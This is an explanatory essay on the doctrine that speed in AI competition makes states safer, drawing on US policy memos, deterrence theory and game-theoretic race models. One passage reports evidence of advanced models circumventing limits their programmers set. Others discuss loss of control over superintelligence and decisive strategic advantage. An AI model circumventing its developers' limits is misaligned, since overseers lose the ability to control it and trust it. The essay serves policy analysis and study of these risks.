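# Whether moving fast in AI makes states safer

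## What does the doctrine of moving fast in AI say?

The move-fast doctrine is the view that in AI competition the risk of being slow outweighs the risk of deploying imperfect systems. Governments and companies usually defend it on security grounds, arguing that hesitation is the greatest danger because a rival is racing to build and field the same technology. The fullest official statements come from the United States under President Donald Trump, whose officials see China as the rival. The doctrine's tone comes partly from the old software motto "move fast and break things", and its defenders now include people who run armed forces.

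Two terms come up throughout the debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models, which can write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect the action to do it more harm than good. For instance, a state may decide against invading its neighbor because it expects to lose, or to suffer terribly even if it wins. A lead in AI therefore deters a rival only if the rival notices it and draws the intended conclusion.

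### Four kinds of speed

People who call for speed in AI may mean any of four things. Development speed is how quickly companies build more capable models. Adoption speed is how quickly armed forces, agencies and the wider economy put existing models to use. Decision speed is how quickly a force observes, decides and acts in a crisis or battle. The fourth meaning is removing regulation, a policy that supporters expect to raise development and adoption speed, as it sometimes would.

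A state can easily be fast at developing AI, adopting it, or making decisions with it without being fast at the others. An army could deploy last year's models to all its staff while companies paused work on new ones, or spend three years certifying an old model while companies trained new ones as fast as they could. A force with excellent AI could still have a commander who insists on waiting a day before making a decision.

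Yet people often use arguments for one kind of speed to support another. In an opinion piece for Fox News in early 2025, a defense technology company began by saying that a split second of "decision advantage" can mean victory for a commander. It then cited DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose cheap models seemed to be closing the gap with American ones, as evidence that "we cannot slow our progress". It ended with procurement, arguing that the country must do in two years what would take a decade under current processes. All three points may be right, but the value of a split second to a commander is no reason to train the next model sooner, and DeepSeek's progress does not show that battlefield decisions should take less time.

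The doctrine also uses security to justify deregulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at the varying AI laws of the American states. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that AI leadership will promote American "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". That claim supports a case against state laws only if those laws slow down something on which security depends. A state rule about children's use of chatbots, for example, might not delay the Air Force at all.

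### The American documents

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. They argued that America should win this race as it won the space race, by innovating faster than its competitors and dismantling unnecessary regulation.

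The space race is an awkward comparison because everyone could tell when the Americans had reached the Moon. A state has to maintain "dominance" year after year, however, and the three officials did not say at what point the AI race would be over.

The body of the plan is more careful than its introduction. Its section on adoption identifies the bottleneck as slow uptake by large organizations, not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. It lists several causes, including distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Deregulation would help with the complicated rules, but it would not supply the missing standards and might make the distrust worse.

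The White House also conceded in the plan that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The government's own account of the race therefore treats unpredictability as an obstacle to adopting AI. The plan also includes tighter export controls to deny adversaries advanced computing power, which can widen a state's lead by slowing its rivals, without any need to speed up its own development.

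The bluntest statement of the doctrine came six months later, in a memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on January 9, 2026. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) In this AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". In the same paragraph, he made the doctrine's central claim, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

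Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend. In a large bureaucracy it can also mean agreement among offices, and he could have meant that, since the surrounding sentences are about cycle times and adoption rates. Either way, the priority is to field systems before everyone has settled everything about them.

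The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, must arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline becomes "a primary procurement criterion". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists contracting and hiring among the possible blockers, along with testing, evaluation and certification. He says officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

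Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are to show how this works:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
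- Project Grant concerns deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration and reports monthly on how fast it deploys and how long its cycles take. Other measures cover usage and effect on missions. The public text contains no measure of errors or accidents, though a classified annex exists. Deterrence appears only in the line on Project Grant, which is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not explain how faster AI would change what an adversary expects.

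Nearly everything in the memo is about how quickly to adopt AI. The 30-day period starts only when a company releases a model, however long the company took to build it. A reader could accept every order Hegseth gave and still think companies should build the next generation of models more slowly.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and has four pillars: adoption, adaptation (using commercial and open-source products where possible), assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Under assurance, they must ensure that the systems they adopt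 are reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested.

Trump's memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to keep performing when conditions vary, including outside those the designers had in mind. Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability means that they can monitor what it does and correct it. To guard against suppliers, the assurance pillar also requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Observers link this demand to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

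In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Hegseth's position is different because he ranks one risk above the other, which only makes sense if the two compete. The timetable suggests that they do. The duty to adopt had no waiting period, while the agencies had 120 days, until early October, to submit common testing methods for review. NSPM-11 also leaves January's 30-day target in place, so the Pentagon has to finish testing a new model within a month or miss its own deadline.

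### The case for speed, and the case against

When the Action Plan came out, Sacks said the United States must win the AI race to remain "the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Advocates also argue that America's rivals will not wait. In the Fox News piece, the company argued that the best Chinese private technology goes straight to the People's Liberation Army, that state-backed capital spares Chinese firms the endless pilot projects of American procurement, and that China has far less governance of AI. Trump made a similar argument in NSPM-11, writing that America's competitors kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight while American agencies faced "undue bureaucracy".

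Officials mostly don't explain why a rival's lead would be so dangerous. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026) summarizes a student debate at Harvard that offered an explanation. The organizers assigned the sides, which may be why the case is so clear-cut. The team defending current strategy argued that the most dangerous risk is technological inferiority and that the best deterrent is to move first. AI might give one power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If so, the team argued, the United States cannot wait for good legislation, and an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later.

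Advocates of moving fast also think the state itself is too slow. Hegseth complained of forces working with models that are "months or years old", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", as reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wanted AI in operators' hands, feedback within days, and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. This reflects a serious point about learning. If a force learns most of what it needs to know about a new tool by using it, a long wait for approval delays the tool and also deprives the force of everything it would have learned in the meantime.

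The advocates' strongest case is cyber defense. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which an attacker could use to break in. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, warning that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hope. If attackers will soon have such tools whatever the United States does, hospitals, banks and utilities should use them first to find and fix their own weak points. This argument supports adopting AI quickly for defense, but it does little to show how quickly anyone should build the model after Mythos.

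Critics hold that the doctrine misreads the competition, and that being predictable and trusted protects a state better than being first. A lead in AI may be too short, or too hard to turn into military power, to be worth the sacrifices it requires. Racing may provoke the rival it is supposed to deter. Systems that their own users cannot predict may fail in a crisis or alarm an adversary into acting early. Allies and suppliers who lose trust in a government may withhold help it needs. The opposing team at the Belfer Center debate argued that winning the race "is not a strategy", because innovation produces security only when institutions can govern and use what they acquire, and AI capabilities may grow faster than institutions do. Many critics could welcome quick adoption of defensive tools and still object to a race to build ever more capable models.

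### How the official position moved in 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had by then left office, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days to review a new model, down from a proposed 90, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

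The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the National Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), still called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The review can delay a release by a month, but the order doesn't limit training, so companies still set the speed of development.

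Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw the June order and NSPM-11 together as a shift from a hands-off policy to a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributed the shift to Mythos, to evidence of advanced models circumventing the limits their programmers had set, and to the Anthropic dispute. Others saw less of a shift. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the assessment with Nguyen, found more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the accountability it promised. The privacy group EPIC thought NSPM-11 paid "lip service" to constitutional rights, and titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare seems right about the direction, since testing that looked like a blocker in January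 had become a presidential requirement by June. But the change is small as long as review of new models remains voluntary.

Trump's statements over the autumn do not settle the matter. On September 13, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). By November 9 he sounded more open to safeguards, judging by Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

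Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports differ on whether he then opposed "any form of robust regulation", as in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), or "any form of globalist regulation", as in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Only the second version leaves room for strict American rules. Either way, Washington was still trying to slow China. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in data centers abroad.

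President Xi Jinping's remarks at the same summit are the nearest Chinese counterpart to these American statements. Xi described AI and the digital economy as "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). This was a call to adopt AI quickly, but Xi also wanted cooperation on safety and said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A summit speech is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories or the Chinese armed forces actually do. Still, American officials who describe China as racing without restraint have to base that claim on Chinese conduct, because Xi is not publicly making the argument that Hegseth made in January.

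## When does being faster make a state safer, according to deterrence theory?

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", but he did not discuss how a rival would react to seeing the United States hurry. The founders of deterrence theory focused on this question in the 1950s and 1960s, because the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build nuclear weapons. They concluded that some kinds of haste protect a state, while others lead a rival to attack it.

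### Threats need assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a deterrent threat works only if the rival believes it, and some threats are easier to believe than others. He remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had first worked out whether it was worthwhile. Going to war over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, so an enemy could reasonably doubt that Britain would do it. Having a better AI model does not remove this kind of doubt about whether a state will carry out its threat.

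The rival must also believe that its opponent will leave it alone if it holds back. A deterrent threat therefore comes with a promise, called assurance. Without that promise, the threat fails because the rival expects to suffer whatever it does. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but gives him no choice. States often leave the promise unspoken, and may have to make a sacrifice before anyone believes it.

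More military power can weaken deterrence. If one side becomes too good at striking by surprise, the other may strike first to avoid losing its weapons. An American lead in AI might discourage China from invading Taiwan, but only if Chinese leaders also believe that the United States will not use the lead against them if they don't invade. Officials who announce a race for "global dominance" give them little reason to believe this.

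### Why haste is dangerous in a crisis

Schelling illustrated the problem of surprise attack with a burglary. A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling then asked whether this kind of fear could feed on itself between two rational players. In his first model, it does not build up gradually. He assigned a value of 1 to peace, 0.5 to a successful surprise attack, −0.5 to suffering one and 0 to both sides attacking at once. He also gave each side some chance, known to both, of attacking by accident or out of madness. If that chance is below one half for both sides, neither has a reason to attack first, and each can see that the other has none. If it is above one half for either side, both attack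 immediately.

Fear of attack builds up on both sides once they rely on imperfect alarms. A more sensitive alarm is less likely to miss bombers but more likely to mistake seagulls for them. A side that grows more afraid will usually make its alarm more sensitive, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and adjusts its own alarm, so both end up in more danger even though each behaves sensibly. Schelling found that in the simplest symmetrical case, they would do better to agree to have no alarms.

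Schelling's historical example was 1914. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation…* (2026) excerpts at length, he described how railways could carry whole armies to the frontier within days, so every general staff wanted to get there first. The timetables were so intricate that stopping halfway would have wrecked them. Full Russian mobilization would threaten Germany. Russia could avoid this by mobilizing only against Austria, but that would leave it exposed because it could not then switch to full mobilization. Schelling thought that if the great powers had been islands, the same technology would have favored whichever country waited for the invasion.

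A state escapes this by having forces that can survive a surprise attack. Its leaders can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if they have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. A force that must launch within fifteen minutes may deter just as well on a normal day, but during a false alarm its commanders must choose between starting a war by mistake and perhaps losing their weapons. The enemy knows this, so it becomes more nervous too.

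AI that helps commanders work out sooner whether an alarm is real gives them more time to decide how to respond. They have less time if AI lets both sides strike within seconds, even if their own system is the faster of the two.

Building weapons quickly can make a state safer. After Sputnik in 1957, Americans realized that a Soviet missile attack might destroy their bombers on the ground. They urgently replaced their large, exposed Atlas missiles with Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. Moving quickly made the United States safer, and because the new missiles could survive an attack and did not need to be fired first, the Soviets also had less reason to fear a sudden attack.

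Schelling even showed how an arms race could be stabilizing. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it starts with 200, an enemy needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Cheating or sprinting ahead therefore becomes harder as both arsenals grow. Schelling warned that the example was too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races, but it shows that the effect of a race depends on what the states are building.

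### The security dilemma

Most weapons are less reassuring than a missile hidden in a submarine. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, analyzes the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening his neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts and seize colonies. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as directed against them, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British navy for years.

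Jervis also found a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He favored building, since at worst Britain would have wasted some money. He never considered that neither side might build. American officials who defend speed in AI tend to leave out the same option, comparing a future led by the United States with one led by China.

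Whether restraint is wise depends largely on what the rival wants. Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), describes two models that give opposite advice. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid, so firmness frightens it into arming, and each side takes the other's response as proof of hostility. British leaders of the 1930s, with the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy was well suited to avoiding needless conflict with a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler wanted more, and the policy helped to destroy Europe.

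Leaders can easily make the opposite error, mistaking a frightened state for an aggressive one, because they know their own intentions and assume that everyone else does. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union would have looked the same as a guilty one. American officials now face the same problem with China, because they can't infer why China is building AI models from how good those models are.

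Charles Glaser, another political scientist, later worked out when arming is the rational choice for a state that could make either mistake. He argues that this depends on the state's power, whether military technology favors attack or defense, and what the state knows about its rival's motives. Arming makes sense if the rival is probably greedy, or if the state cannot defend itself any other way. A state that races for these reasons may still end up at war, but restraint would have left it worse off. In other cases, the state had a safer option and raced by mistake. Many arms races have ended in war, but neither that fact nor a rival's hostility is enough to show whether racing was a mistake.

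Jervis sorted the technological side of the problem into four worlds, according to whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Defense has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | States alarm one another, but all can still be fairly secure | The most dangerous world: every state must prepare to strike quickly, and nobody can tell why a rival is arming |
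| **States can tell them apart** | The safest world: states can arm for defense without alarming anyone | Peaceful states can recognize one another, but an aggressor has good opportunities |

Today's AI belongs mostly in the top row. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. But this also means that a foreign observer looking at a new data center cannot tell whether it will be used to design drugs or plan air strikes. Even a single use can be ambiguous, since a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for patching them and for breaking in.

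### How much trust does restraint require?

Game theory can quantify this. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. The table below shows how one state values each outcome, and the rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, since 4 is better than 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race, since 2 is better than 0. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Each hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too.

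Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above two-thirds. Schelling gave the general rule in a footnote, which is to compare the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from failing to attack by mistake. Here a state loses 1 (4 − 3) if it races by mistake and 2 (2 − 0) if it holds back by mistake, so holding back is better only if the rival is more than twice as likely to hold back as to race.

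Small changes to the payoffs can change the game. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back at any level of trust. The state should race even if it is certain that its rival will not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, though both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. Reassurance alone cannot fix this. The players need an enforceable agreement, or the prospect of meeting again so many times that cheating now would leave them worse off later.

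Now suppose racing alone is still worth 3, but holding back while the rival races is worth 1 instead of 0. Holding back then brings 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls from two-thirds to one half. Jervis thought the harm a state suffers when it is exploited this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being second can wait to see what its rival does before responding. He pointed to the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the payoff from holding back while the rival races. Opponents of a crash program believed the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviets built the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

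A country can also make being second less dangerous for its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to panic. Secure nuclear forces, good cyber defenses, and the ability to copy the leader quickly would similarly protect a state that trails in AI.

If both states consider a mutual race the worst outcome, but each would still like to race alone, they are playing Chicken. Each then wants to convince the other that it will never slow down. A politician who says that nothing can stop his country's AI program may be trying to do this. The tactic works well unless the other country's politicians say the same.

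### When a rival cannot wait

In these games the worst a rival can do is race, but a rival that is falling behind may also attack, and attacking can be rational. James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach one because at least one side would have a reason to break the deal later and no authority can enforce it, which is known as a commitment problem. Robert Powell extended the argument in 2006, tracing many wars to large, rapid shifts in power.

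Suppose a declining state expects to secure 60 units of whatever it cares about by fighting now, but only 10 after its rival has pulled ahead. The rising state wants to avoid a war and can hand over at most 30 today. Waiting would then bring the declining state 40 in total, so it fights. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but its leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. If the shift in power were smaller and left the declining state with 40 later on, waiting would bring 70 and peace would hold.

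This kind of attack is preventive, meaning that a state attacks now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. Schelling's burglar shoots because he fears a bullet in the next second, but a state that launches a preventive attack may be in no immediate danger. The speed of development affects how much power shifts before the two sides can strike a new bargain. A slow leader gives its rival time to adapt or negotiate, while a fast one may convince the rival that this year is its last good chance to act.

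Fearon noted in a later paper on arming that several models combining arming with a decision to attack allow only one round of arming. These models are of little use for studying how a race develops over years, which requires a different kind of model.

### Is a superintelligence race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, applied this theory to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They granted the main premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mostly concerned with survival. They argued that these premises give states strong reason not to race.

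An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it undermines that power's ability to retaliate. It must also arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual advance. But if Chinese or Russian leaders believed that an American project was about to undermine their ability to retaliate, they would have reason to attack its data centers or chip factories before it finished. They might hold back for any of three reasons. They might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. They might not know about the project, but a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. Or they might think they could win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

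A system would also be hardest to control after a sudden jump in ability, because methods that worked on the previous model might fail on the new one and engineers would have little time to invent others. If they did keep control, a handful of people would hold as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubted that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

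They concluded that each state would rather hold back if the other does, which makes the race a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (They printed the 2 and the 0 swapped, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence, and large data centers are visible to satellites.

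The one-ninth figure depends on the assumed payoffs, and another of their examples shows how a state could conclude that it should race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of their own, they will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose lowering the 20 percent risk. If China would also rather not build a superintelligence, mutual inspection can give each side grounds to believe that about the other.

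By contrast, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that in a winner-takes-all contest both powers must race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because the winner alone gets the prize while the whole world shares the risk of extinction. The commentary calls this trap the "suicide region" and argues that trust cannot get anyone out of it.

This mixes two motives that are separate in the games. The fear that the other side will build superintelligence first is also present in a trust dilemma, and reassurance can reduce it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state must also prefer winning alone to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. That might be true of a government that wants supremacy, but the danger of the technology makes winning alone less attractive. If winning alone is worth 5 when the state keeps control and 0 when it does not, a one-in-five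 chance of losing control lowers the expected value to 4. If mutual restraint is also worth 4, any higher chance of losing control makes restraint the better choice. The fact that everyone shares the risk does not strengthen the case for racing, because if the rival is holding back, the state that races creates all of the danger itself.

Critics of racing can also be careless with payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, began with a prisoner's dilemma, which they took to be how advocates of racing see the situation, and revised the payoffs to reflect the dangers of a race and their doubts about total victory. They said that racing was no longer the dominant strategy in one revised version, where a state gets 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. That is strictly correct, but racing is never worse in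 this table and is better whenever the rival might race, so a cautious state would still race. Their stronger point is that one state's racing can influence its rival's choice. If the US races because it predicts that China will, it can persuade Chinese leaders that they must race too, and so make the prediction come true.

The researcher Katja Grace made the related point on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that building AI quickly is not necessarily in people's interest just because many of them are doing it as fast as they can. She compared them to cities racing to haul the biggest wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing what is inside.

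Katzke and Futerman have the stronger argument about superintelligence as its advocates describe it, as long as leaders on both sides take the risk of losing control seriously. If leaders think that risk is negligible, they face a prisoner's dilemma again. Ordinary AI is different, because a state that adopts a useful model for logistics or medical research gains from it whatever its rival does, and it would not be a disaster if everyone adopted such models. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

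### Four conditions

For a lead in AI to make a state safer, four things have to be true:

- **The lead lasts.** If a rival can catch up before the leader has made use of its advantage, the leader has paid for a race and is back where it started.
- **The lead converts into power.** Better models must change what the state can do to others, or prevent others from doing to it.
- **The rival neither matches the lead nor attacks it.** A rival that speeds up in response turns racing alone into a mutual race, and one that expects to be helpless later may use force or sabotage now.
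- **Haste does not cost the leader control of its own systems.** A state that cannot direct its most powerful AI does not have the advantage it raced for.

These conditions conflict with one another. A small lead that adds little military power may not worry rivals, but it won't deter them. The longer and more useful the lead is expected to be, the more reason a rival has to match it or attack, and the harder the leader has to push its own engineers.

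## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

In a two-by-two game, each side makes a single choice and the payoffs are fixed. Since 2013, researchers have built larger models of an AI race, in which the payoffs depend on how far ahead a player is, how dangerous the technology is, and how soon each side finds out what the other is doing. The models are poor forecasts because most of their numbers are illustrative, but they are useful for showing what an argument depends on. In each model, researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

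### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff from a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

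Surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, there is no disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because both take full precautions. The chance of disaster is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety until the rival would no longer benefit from catching up. A team that knows neither capability bears the added risk of any safety cut whenever it wins, without knowing whether it needed the cut to win.

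"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can skimp on safety to build AI first. With one set of parameters, the risk of disaster is 42 percent when there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Halving the enmity, which is how much each team minds another team winning, lowers the risk to 23 percent. Having five teams instead of two, with the original enmity, raises it to 67 percent. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent.

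In this model, a team with a large enough lead can be careful and still win, which gives some support to the argument for speed. But the model assigns the teams' capabilities at random, and a team can gain ground only by giving up safety. A team that races for a longer lead therefore gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to allow. The teams also choose only once, so none of them can respond to a rival that slows down.

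### Two states and a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made the players two states, each of which either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone loses control of its AI. If the winner paused, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, and four quantities decide the rest:

- The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads the laggard.
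- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of winning, and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how much luck there is in the result. With more luck, cutting corners buys less.

If two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Putting these values into the formulas of Roussel and colleagues gives two thresholds. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race, an outcome they call Preemption. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two thresholds,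 the states face a trust dilemma, which they call Trust.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states behaved alike, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses even though the laggard races. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62 percent, but it avoids the danger its own racing would create. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Supporters of the move-fast doctrine fear this outcome, in which the responsible country slows down and the other one catches up.

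However, if losing control is four times as bad as winning is good, the same leader still pauses, and now the laggard does too. Two evenly matched states would have needed to trust each other for both to pause. A lead can therefore make restraint easier, provided that the leader uses it to slow down. How long the leader can go slowly depends on how fast the laggard closes the gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a laggard that starts six months behind overtakes the leader after about 12 months, but the model assumes a 12-month catch-up time.

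Two features of the model make its conclusion look stronger than it is. When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, so the pause is a careful race. The value of a lasting ban would instead depend on how content each state is with the world as it is. The 15 percent figure is also rough. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale, but the model requires an estimate of how much of that risk comes from racing.

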